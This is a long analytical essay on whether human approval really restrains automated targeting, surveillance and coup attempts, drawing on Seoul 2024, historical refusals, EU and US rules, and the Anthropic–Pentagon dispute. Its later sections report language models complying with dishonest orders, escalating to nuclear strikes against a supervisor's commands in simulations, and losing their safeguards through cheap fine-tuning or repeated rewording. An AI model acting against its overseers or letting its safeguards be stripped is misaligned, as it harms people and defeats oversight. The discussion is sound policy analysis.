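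The explanation in that report would matter whether or not software was involved. A reviewer who opened the target file would have seen the site described as military, and even after an hour of study might not have learned that the description was wrong. A recent photograph of children in the playground would have helped more than extra time. Likewise, knowing where the coalition's aircraft were would have helped the Patriot crew more than extra time.

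### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how much a person's experience affects their willingness to accept a machine's answer. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI system, and whether they described the adviser as highly competent or less so.

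People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most experience. Task difficulty and the description of the adviser also affected how often people switched.

If soldiers behave the same way, a short course on a new targeting system could make them worse reviewers by replacing suspicion with too much trust. Hawley's account of the Patriot supports this, since the army taught its crews to rely on the computer without teaching them when it failed. But the experiment surveyed members of the public, and nobody would die if they were wrong. A trained officer might be more careful, or might defer more because a superior is waiting. The experiment also compared people who already differed in experience, so it cannot prove that gaining experience changes behaviour.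 Armies could find out by testing the same officers before and after training, with some of the machine's recommendations deliberately wrong.

### The last few hundred metres in Ukraine

In all these cases a person was at least supposed to be able to stop the attack, but drones in Ukraine increasingly finish their attacks without human control. A pilot usually flies a small explosive drone by watching video from its camera. As the drone descends towards a vehicle, hills and buildings weaken the radio signal, and enemy jammers near the target often cut it. Many drones therefore miss in the last few hundred metres.

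Terminal guidance takes over that final stretch. The pilot finds a vehicle on the video and marks it. Software on the drone then follows the marked patch from frame to frame and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture, so the drone no longer needs a signal. The software only has to follow the object the pilot selected, so it doesn't need to recognise a tank.

In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar writes that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10 and 20 percent to around 70 or 80 percent, so Ukrainian forces can destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Her account draws heavily on Ukrainian officials and developers, some of whom have products to sell. Results would also vary with the weather, the jamming and the pilot's skill. Some improvement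 is easy to believe, because the software solves a known problem, but no independent trial supports the exact rates.

A hit means the drone struck the object the pilot marked, or another one that the software followed by mistake. If the marked truck drives behind a similar one, the software may follow the wrong truck. If the pilot has mistaken a civilian van for a military one, terminal guidance makes the mistake more likely to be fatal.

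As with TAF Drones' Last Mile module, a person still chooses the target but cannot call off the attack after losing the link. Each choice also causes more destruction. If the hit rate rises from 15 to 75 percent, a hundred approved attacks produce 75 hits instead of 15, with the same number of pilots and decisions. Developers are also working on software that recognises vehicles and could select them as targets after the link is lost. The drone would meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system only once it could select targets itself, and that change might require just a software update.

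### Russell on scale

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the number of people needed to launch an attack matters more than whether a machine picks the right target. In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, he argued that because autonomous weapons need no individual human supervision, a small group could launch as many as it could afford. He imagined a shipping container holding a million small armed drones, each able to find and kill a person. He expects such weapons to become cheap, selective weapons of mass destruction that could kill everybody of a certain age or ethnic group in a city and leave the city intact.

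Killing a million people with rifles takes a large army, whose soldiers need food, transport and orders they are willing to follow. Nuclear weapons already let a few people kill many, but they are very hard to make and destroy the territory an attacker may want. Russell's weapons would have neither drawback, and greater accuracy would make them worse in the wrong hands.

His argument depends on more than autonomy. Someone has to manufacture a million drones, hide them, charge them and bring them within range, and the victims may have nets, jammers or drones of their own. A few hundred drones would be much easier to assemble and might be enough to kill a country's opposition leaders, so his argument is more immediate for targeted killing than for massacre.

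A rule that a person must approve every target would limit the scale of an attack only if each approval took time. At 20 seconds each, about 700 people could approve a million killings in one eight-hour shift. At an hour each, it would take 125,000 people. If one person could approve a whole list with one button press, the rule would not limit the scale at all.

### Records that would settle it

Armed forces could show how much their reviewers restrain them, because many targeting systems already record what users do. The useful facts for each proposed target are what the software recommended, what evidence the reviewer opened, how long the reviewer took, what they decided and why. The records should also include the software's score and the threshold in use that day.

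As with HART, knowing how often reviewers agree with the software would not be enough by itself. If reviewers had caught 60 percent of the errors on a list like the one Lavender is said to have produced, they would have rejected at least 6 percent of the list. A much lower rejection rate would have been a warning sign, but investigators would still need to know how many of the approved targets were wrong.

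An army could test its human approval process by drawing a random sample of approved and rejected targets and having a separate team examine each one with fresh intelligence and no knowledge of the first decision. It could also plant errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, with a safeguard to prevent any attack on the false targets. The test should include both obvious mistakes and files that look correct but contain old information, and it should run on both busy and quiet days.

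Restraint is harder to measure than accuracy. If a reviewer rejects one house and the next name on the list takes its place, the army drops the same number of bombs. Investigators would have to compare total strikes and civilian deaths in periods when reviewers had more time or authority to refuse with those in periods when they had less. Comparing long reviews with short ones would be misleading, because officers spend longer on difficult cases, where more civilians may be at risk. A rule change that applied to every target, such as a sudden requirement for a second approver, would provide better evidence if the fighting stayed much the same.

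Investigators would need some evidence from outside the army to count civilian harm, including hospital records, interviews with survivors and photographs of the site, because pilots cannot see who was inside a building. They would then have to link each death to a particular approval. The Gaza health ministry counted about 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks of the war, but investigators cannot tell from that total how many followed a recommendation from Lavender, or how many a longer review would have prevented.

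No army has published records of this kind. Protecting current operations is a fair reason to withhold individual files, but a much weaker reason to withhold totals from past years or to keep the files from an inspector with a security clearance.

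## Have people refused orders, and would machines?

A soldier who recognises an unlawful order protects people only if he refuses, delays or exposes it. The argument that human staff limit a ruler's power therefore depends on how often people have done this and whether it changed the outcome.

### Seoul, December 2024

President Yoon of South Korea declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly could demand an end to it by a majority vote of all its members, so his plan required soldiers and police to keep members out or remove them. *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (Moon, 2025), the Constitutional Court's verdict dismissing Yoon, found that he told the army's special warfare commander to break down the doors and drag people out.

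*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes several officers who did not do as they were told. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times to approve the special forces' helicopter flight across Seoul because nobody would tell him clearly what it was for. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, under orders to bring members out of the building, told his troops to wait on the far side of the bridge. The deputy head of the intelligence service ignored a direct call from Yoon asking him to help arrest politicians. At one army corps, a legal officer advised that the martial law order was unconstitutional, and the corps sent no troops.

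The Assembly voted against martial law at 01:02. Kim's refusals had delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes. *Who do the soldiers stand for?*, a commentary from Asia News Network, argues that the plan would probably have worked without those refusals and the other officers' decisions. But the helicopters arrived 82 minutes before the vote, which was enough time for determined soldiers to clear a building, so what the troops did after landing probably mattered at least as much as the delay. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police.

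Some of the restraint may have come from above. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that the criminal court took account of efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force when it sentenced Yoon to life in prison instead of death. Both sides appealed the judgment.

Many others obeyed that night. About 300 police officers surrounded the Assembly's entrances, according to the Star Tribune's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*, and some members had to climb a wall to get in. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, ordered the blockade, but Won counts him among those who resisted because he did not help arrest members or track down the people on Yoon's list. The criminal court sentenced Cho to 12 years in prison.

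The troops sent to the election commission were just as inconsistent. The Korea Times (2024) reports that they stalled by eating instant noodles at a nearby shop, and that a member of the Assembly credits them with keeping the servers in the building. But the Constitutional Court found that troops there confiscated staff members' phones and filmed the computer systems.

An earlier order in the same plot met no effective resistance, and the armed forces flew drones into North Korea in October 2024. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports an appeal court's finding that Yoon meant to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law. Flying a drone over hostile territory looks like ordinary military work, so anyone who didn't know the purpose had little reason to object.

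### Leipzig and Moscow

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. The authorities had instructions to stop such demonstrations and had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, though some of the militiamen did not turn up. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the local party, called Berlin for a decision, got no clear answer in time, and told the security forces to hold back unless the crowd attacked them.

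No clear order to shoot seems to have reached the police that evening, so nobody had to refuse one. The government's dependence on people still restrained it, because a local official had to decide how to respond to a crowd that size and was unwilling to start a massacre. Larger marches followed, and the party leader, Erich Honecker, lost office nine days later. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, write that other leaders pushed him out because they feared his hard line would bring them all down.

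In August 1991, the Soviet defence minister, the head of the KGB and other senior officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, opposed them from its parliament building, with a large crowd outside. The plotters prepared to storm the building on the second night. Officers of Alpha, the KGB unit that would have led the assault, were unwilling to attack, and several generals held back or contacted Yeltsin's side. The assault did not take place, and the coup collapsed the next day.

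These refusals probably changed the outcome, since trained troops could have taken the building, though with heavy loss of life. But the participants later disagreed about whether anyone had given a final order. After Yeltsin's victory, every officer who had waited to see which side would win had a reason to say he had refused on principle.

### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, ground radar had not confirmed any, and he had doubts about the new system. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

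Petrov doubted a machine's output. Nobody had ordered him to attack, and he had no authority to launch missiles, so he is an example of good human review rather than of refusing to do harm. His superiors might also have dismissed the warning, so nobody can know whether he prevented a nuclear war.

### Beijing and Paris

The Chinese government declared martial law in Beijing in May 1989, after weeks of student protests. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead his troops into the city. The army went in under other officers, and a military court later sentenced Xu to five years in prison. Crowds blocked the first columns, which delayed the operation by about two weeks. In early June, soldiers with tanks killed hundreds of unarmed protesters. Croissant and colleagues note a few reports of soldiers mixing with demonstrators, but no intact unit changed sides.

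Xu's case shows that refusing an order may not stop it when a commander can replace those who refuse. Xu went to prison for refusing orders, while Cho, the South Korean police chief, went to prison for obeying them, in each case because of who held power afterwards.

Most compliance is routine. In July 1942 French police agreed to round up foreign and stateless Jews in Paris for the German occupiers. Clerks drew about 27,000 names from a card index the police had compiled, and on 16 and 17 July several thousand officers went to the addresses. They arrested about 13,000 people, including more than 4,000 children. The Germans murdered most of them at Auschwitz.

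Few officers refused openly, but some warned families beforehand, which helps to explain why the police found fewer than half of the people on the list. The leaks saved lives, although they did not stop the operation. An automated system that handled every step from the card index to the arrest would not have warned anyone.

### Forty uprisings

These cases cannot show how common refusal is. People remember Petrov and the colonels in Seoul because they defied expectations and things turned out well, while the clerk who obediently copied out a list of addresses is usually forgotten. This makes refusal look more common than it was. But quiet resistance also goes unrecorded, which has the opposite effect. Nennstiel (2025), a review of research on how protesters deal with security forces, describes disobedience that ranges from covert to overt. Soldiers who stall by lingering over a meal seldom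 get into the history books unless a parliament investigates.

A better method is to choose the events first and then look at what the army did in each. Croissant and colleagues did this for 1946 to 2014. They started with 79 mostly nonviolent campaigns against authoritarian rulers and kept the 40 in which, by their criteria, the police had failed to contain the protests and the ruler needed the army. These counts come from their list of cases:

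| What the army did | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale violence | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Declined to, or backed the protesters | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 1 of the 5 with data |

The army did not defend the ruler in 21 of the 40 crises, which is far too often to call military restraint a myth. The ruler usually fell even when the army did shoot, but the aftermath differed more. Five years later, the country was a democracy in 80 percent of the cases where the army held back and in 26 percent of those where it used violence.

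The figures overstate human restraint in one respect, because the list leaves out every protest that obedient police ended without the army. They also do not prove that the army's choice caused the outcome, since generals may abandon a ruler because they can see that he will fall anyway. Croissant and colleagues count the decisions of military leaders, who have institutional interests, so the data are weak evidence about the conscience of ordinary soldiers. GIGA, a German research institute involved in the project, attributes defections in three case studies, including East Germany, to rulers who failed to credibly promise their generals rewards and threaten them with punishment.

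Rulers can also improve their chances of being obeyed by choosing who serves. In 17 of the 40 cases, the ruler had filled military posts with people from his own ethnic group, sect or region, or from another loyal group. Eleven of those 17 armies (65 percent) used large-scale violence, compared with eight of the other 23 (35 percent). With so few cases, the gap could be due to chance, but it fits the earlier calculation, in which careful selection achieved much of what automation would.

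Protesters' behaviour also affects how security forces defect. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that nonviolent campaigns made security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides were more likely in violent ones. An earlier brief by Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, counts shirking as a form of defection and finds that defection substantially raises a nonviolent campaign's chances of success. A robot deployed against protesters would have no equivalent of shirking unless someone designed one.

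### Software that refuses

If people refuse only some of the time, machines might in principle refuse more reliably. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to put rules against assisting coups into the documents that govern their models' behavior. The models would follow the law, and those that help to build new AI would refuse to insert secret loyalties or bypass security. Several independent groups would try to make the models break these rules. Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier, so that a single corrupted model could not control the whole force. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make the related legal argument in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that designers should build AI agents to refuse illegal orders, above all when the agents work for governments.

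Such a machine would not fear a court martial or wait to see who was winning before deciding whether to refuse. If every robot in a force ran the same model and that model refused an order, the whole force would refuse it, which is very hard for human soldiers to coordinate. The danger is that someone could word an order to get past the rule, and then every robot would obey it.

Some of the refusals in Seoul would probably have been easier for software to make than others. Kim Moon-sang applied something close to a written rule, that a flight with no stated purpose gets no clearance. A program could apply the same rule, but someone could get past it by entering a false purpose. The corps's legal officer had to judge whether the declaration was constitutional. Cho Sung-hyun, in Won's account, sensed that his order was wrong, which is harder to specify in a program. Obeying the law may also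 not be enough. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, an AI company trains a system to carry out any legal instruction, and the system then obeys legal but unethical instructions that could later make a coup possible.

### How reliably models refuse now

There is little public evidence on how AI systems would respond to unlawful military orders, and the closest experiments are discouraging. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) reports experiments in which people and language models were told to cheat for someone else, for instance by misreporting dice rolls that determined a payment. When the instruction was openly dishonest, most people refused and the models usually complied. Explicit prohibitions made the models refuse more often, but not always. The stakes were small, and developers have since replaced the models, so the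 result does not show how a current system would respond to an order to arrest members of parliament.

In other experiments, language models disobeyed orders by using force rather than by refusing to use it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two sets of simulations that put language models in charge of military decisions. In the first, from 2024, all five models escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In the second, from 2025, researchers tested 12 newer models and saw nuclear strikes that went against a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not remove the risk. The models in both studies are now out of date, and neither study tested whether a model would refuse an unlawful order. But the results show why designers would want a machine that can decline to use force and can never start using it on its own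 initiative.

Even a low failure rate may be too high if a commander can keep trying. If a model refuses an unlawful order 99 percent of the time, and each rewording has an independent chance of success, a commander who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of at least one acceptance. A colonel who has refused the same request twice will remember it. Software could also keep a record, provided the commander cannot erase it or start a fresh copy.

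A convincing test would mix unlawful orders with similar lawful ones, vary the wording, and give the same set to serving officers. The lawful orders are needed because a machine that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Comparing the machine's answers with the officers' would show whether it was an improvement.

### Whose law, and who can change the machine

Even judges with months to think disagree about which instructions officials must obey. Yoon had a press secretary draft guidance that defended martial law with false claims. The trial court acquitted him of abusing his power by doing so, reasoning that presidential secretaries still had to perform their duties when an instruction rested on false information. The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal* reports that the appeal court convicted him and held that officials need not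 follow unlawful or unjust instructions. The Supreme Court upheld the seven-year sentence in July 2026, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

A machine would have had minutes to decide whether the declaration of martial law was valid. South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule this declaration invalid. Designers could tell the machine to wait for a court when the law is in doubt, which would at least cause delay. But a ruler may control the courts or have already changed the law. In 1942 French law allowed officials to intern foreign Jews, so a machine that followed the law would have made the arrests.

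Retraining is a more basic weakness. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, on ten harmful examples removed much of its resistance to harmful requests, at a cost of less than 20 US cents. A government that holds a copy of a model can retrain it without asking the developer, even if the contract forbids it. In Beijing the authorities had to find other officers willing to lead Xu's army, whereas a few engineers could retrain the software and send the update to every robot.

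Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards. They reply that no single person could remove some of them, and that leaders may never contemplate seizing power if no clear opportunity arises. Making the robots reject any update that the legislature and a court had not both approved could strengthen this defence, but it would again depend on people who were willing to refuse.

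### A weapon that disobeys

Armed forces are uneasy about giving even human soldiers a right to refuse orders. South Korean law requires soldiers to obey their superiors' official orders. *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the defence ministry is considering letting them object to orders of doubtful legality and, in certain cases, refuse them. Opposition lawmakers fear that soldiers could abuse such a rule and disrupt the chain of command.

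Commanders would have more reason for that fear with machines. Suppose a force issues 10,000 orders a day and one is unlawful. A machine that caught the unlawful one but also refused 1 percent of the lawful ones would refuse about 101 orders a day, about 100 of them wrongly. An enemy could cause more mistaken refusals by painting red crosses on its trucks. The force would soon demand an override, and someone planning a coup would want to control it.

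A short list of forbidden acts would cause fewer mistakes. A robot might refuse to enter the parliament building or detain its members, whoever gave the order. Armies already accept some built-in refusals, such as nuclear weapons that will not arm without a code. Such a list would have covered the order to drag members out of parliament in Seoul, but not the drone flights into North Korea, which looked like ordinary operations against an enemy.

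Governments that expect to obey the law have the least to lose by buying such weapons. A ruler who already intends to break the law would order the version without the list, so a legislature that wanted the restraint would have to require it before such a ruler took office.

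## Can a requirement of human control be enforced?

A rule that a person must approve each fine, arrest or strike works only if someone can find out when the state breaks it. The main rules differ more in who checks compliance than in what they require.

| Rule | What it requires | Who checks | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No serious decision by software alone | Data protection authorities and courts | Broad exceptions |
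| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Systems that people can understand, override and stop | National regulators | Does not cover armed forces |
| London police policy | An officer reviews every face recognition alert | The police, or a court if someone sues | The police write the policy |
| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The Pentagon | No definition of "appropriate" |

### Decisions by software alone

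Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if another law allows it and protects the person's interests. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human look at the case. Police investigations fall under a separate directive with a similar rule.

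European courts have made it harder to use the token approvals that Green describes to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score from the German company SCHUFA is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same year, an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled for Uber drivers who had lost their accounts after software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

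A court can therefore reject human review that is only a rubber stamp, at least when it can make the company show what its reviewers did. But somebody has to bring the case. A driver notices when she can no longer log in, whereas a person may never learn that software has put them on a surveillance list.

### Two people for each face

The EU's AI Act regulates the review itself in more detail. Under Article 14, developers have to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

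The check depends on the two people working separately. Suppose each rejects 60 percent of false alerts and 10 percent of correct ones, like the invented reviewer in the London example. If they judge independently and either can block a match, together they reject 84 percent of false alerts and 19 percent of correct ones. A second reviewer who sees the first's answer and always agrees adds nothing. The Act requires the system to log who verified each match. If the agency also kept both answers, an inspector could look for disagreements. Two independent reviewers with these rejection rates would disagree on nearly half of the false alerts, so a pair who never disagreed would probably not be working separately.

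The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Police, border and asylum agencies are the most likely to use such systems, but EU or national lawmakers can exempt them from the two-person check if they consider it disproportionate. The EU has also postponed Article 14 for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A different part of the Act already bans most live face recognition by police in public places, and normally requires a court or independent authority to approve each permitted use in advance.

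### Rules an agency sets for itself

In London, the Metropolitan Police's own policy requires officers to review live facial recognition alerts. The High Court upheld that policy in April 2026. According to the force's press release, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the court found that the policy complies with human rights law and contains clear, precise and effective safeguards. The force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, said that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. He also asked the government and Parliament not to over-regulate the technology.

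The ruling gives the public some protection, because the force would risk another lawsuit if it abandoned those safeguards. But the mistaken stop of Shaun Thompson, whose challenge the court rejected, shows that officers can still be careless under a lawful policy.

The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI output for arrests, searches, civil penalties or refusals of benefits. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including these prohibitions, if the law and government-wide policy allow it. The officer must document the reasons. Emergencies may justify some exceptions, but a rule the department can waive for itself restrains junior staff much more than it does the leadership.

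### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

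American officials have defended the flexible wording by saying that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. This is reasonable, since a gun that shoots down rockets needs different rules from a drone that targets people. But Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. An inspector would therefore have no standard for identifying a violation.

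On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it, and requires a review every year after that. The defence department does not appear to have announced a new version. The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop, who supervises a system without having to approve its decisions, would satisfy that definition.

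The memorandum leaves commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use, and nobody can sue the government to enforce it. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz note that it places accountability in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. The privacy group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

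Military doctrine has also started to anticipate less human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 and has not published. The guidance describes current practice as having a human in the loop, and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the guidance, the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, but these raise serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official's statement and the guidance can both be true, because the guidance is describing future systems when it discusses reduced human control. But the latest edition available to the public dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot follow how the standard changes.

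The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed firmer rules in its June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill. Operators would need to be able to supervise weapons, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to record how its systems select targets and keep a register of failures and near misses. The bill would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. These duties would give an inspector something to check, although the committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The office that would have to test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

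The Pentagon already lacks staff to support its guidelines for responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published answers from officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their projects' requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment. The division that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to reliably estimate how common these problems are across the full set, and some were at an early stage.

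The Pentagon has been quicker to organise the use of these weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and by early December an internal memo had set deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

A supplier can also try to require human control through its contract, as Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, did with the Pentagon. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and that September it insisted that it be allowed "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except two, on mass surveillance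 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. The designation also stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

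The department holds that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain him, but none of them chose Anthropic's executives. The department also feared that people could die if a model refused a request during an operation. A Pentagon official said that the military issues only lawful orders, according to JURIST's *US District Judge blocks government ban on Anthropic AI* (2026), and Trump accused the company of putting American lives at risk.

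Anthropic feared that its products could help with mass surveillance or run autonomous armed drones. It argued that the government was punishing the company for speaking publicly about these dangers, not merely choosing another supplier. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with every defence contractor, a much larger loss than one contract.

An "any lawful use" clause does not itself remove human control, because the armed forces must still follow the laws of war and the Pentagon's directive. But no American statute requires human approval of each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite its directive.

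Two courts have ruled, under different statutes, on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures on 26 March. At a later hearing, government lawyers argued that AI models are so large and opaque that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. One of her reasons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, was that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. MeriTalk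 notes that the department could still choose another supplier by lawful means.

The statute in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second statute covers manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under this second statute by two votes to one. The majority held that the government did not have to show hostile intent, and that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of what the company had said. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malice.

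Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a possible operation would break its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment.

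Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling could affect every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. For now, the designation that Lin struck down stays blocked and the other remains in force.

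The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it harder to sell the armed forces an AI system that refuses unlawful orders, as Davidson and O'Keefe have proposed. Such a system might sometimes refuse a lawful order by mistake, and the department could now treat that as a supply-chain risk. The June memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable a system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

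The digital rights group EFF supported Anthropic in court but considers such contracts a weak substitute for law. In *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), it objects that a few powerful people in the military and at a company decide in private negotiations how much surveillance Americans face. It wants Congress to pass privacy protections so that the public doesn't have to depend on what companies refuse to do. The EFF also notes that Judge Lin did not decide whether a company's limits on the use of its product are themselves protected speech.

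Events support the EFF's point. Huamani reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. One company's limits cannot bind other suppliers, and a company with no access to a deployed model may never learn that a customer has broken its limits. A statute would apply to every supplier and to the government's own software.

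### Two more years in Geneva

An international rule would also bind other countries' armed forces, if their governments accepted it. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At its review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, states gave a group of government experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts will recommend its legal form in 2028, so it may or may not become binding.

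Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted states to negotiate, within one year, a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. They argued that the experts had already identified the elements of a treaty and that armies were deploying the weapons while talks continued. Stop Killer Robots would ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

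Opponents reply that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons and are adequate. Anews reported that the United States and Russia opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the new mandate a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

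Supporters could move the negotiations to the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote. States banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 through treaties negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three might still stigmatize the weapons, but it would not bind the countries most able to build them.

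### One weapon, two settings

Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can partly verify an agreement on nuclear missiles by counting silos in satellite photographs. But a Patriot battery looks the same whether or not an operator must authorise each launch, and a drone that waits for its pilot may need only a software update to choose targets itself. Inspectors could watch a demonstration in which someone approved every shot, but the army could change the setting after they left.

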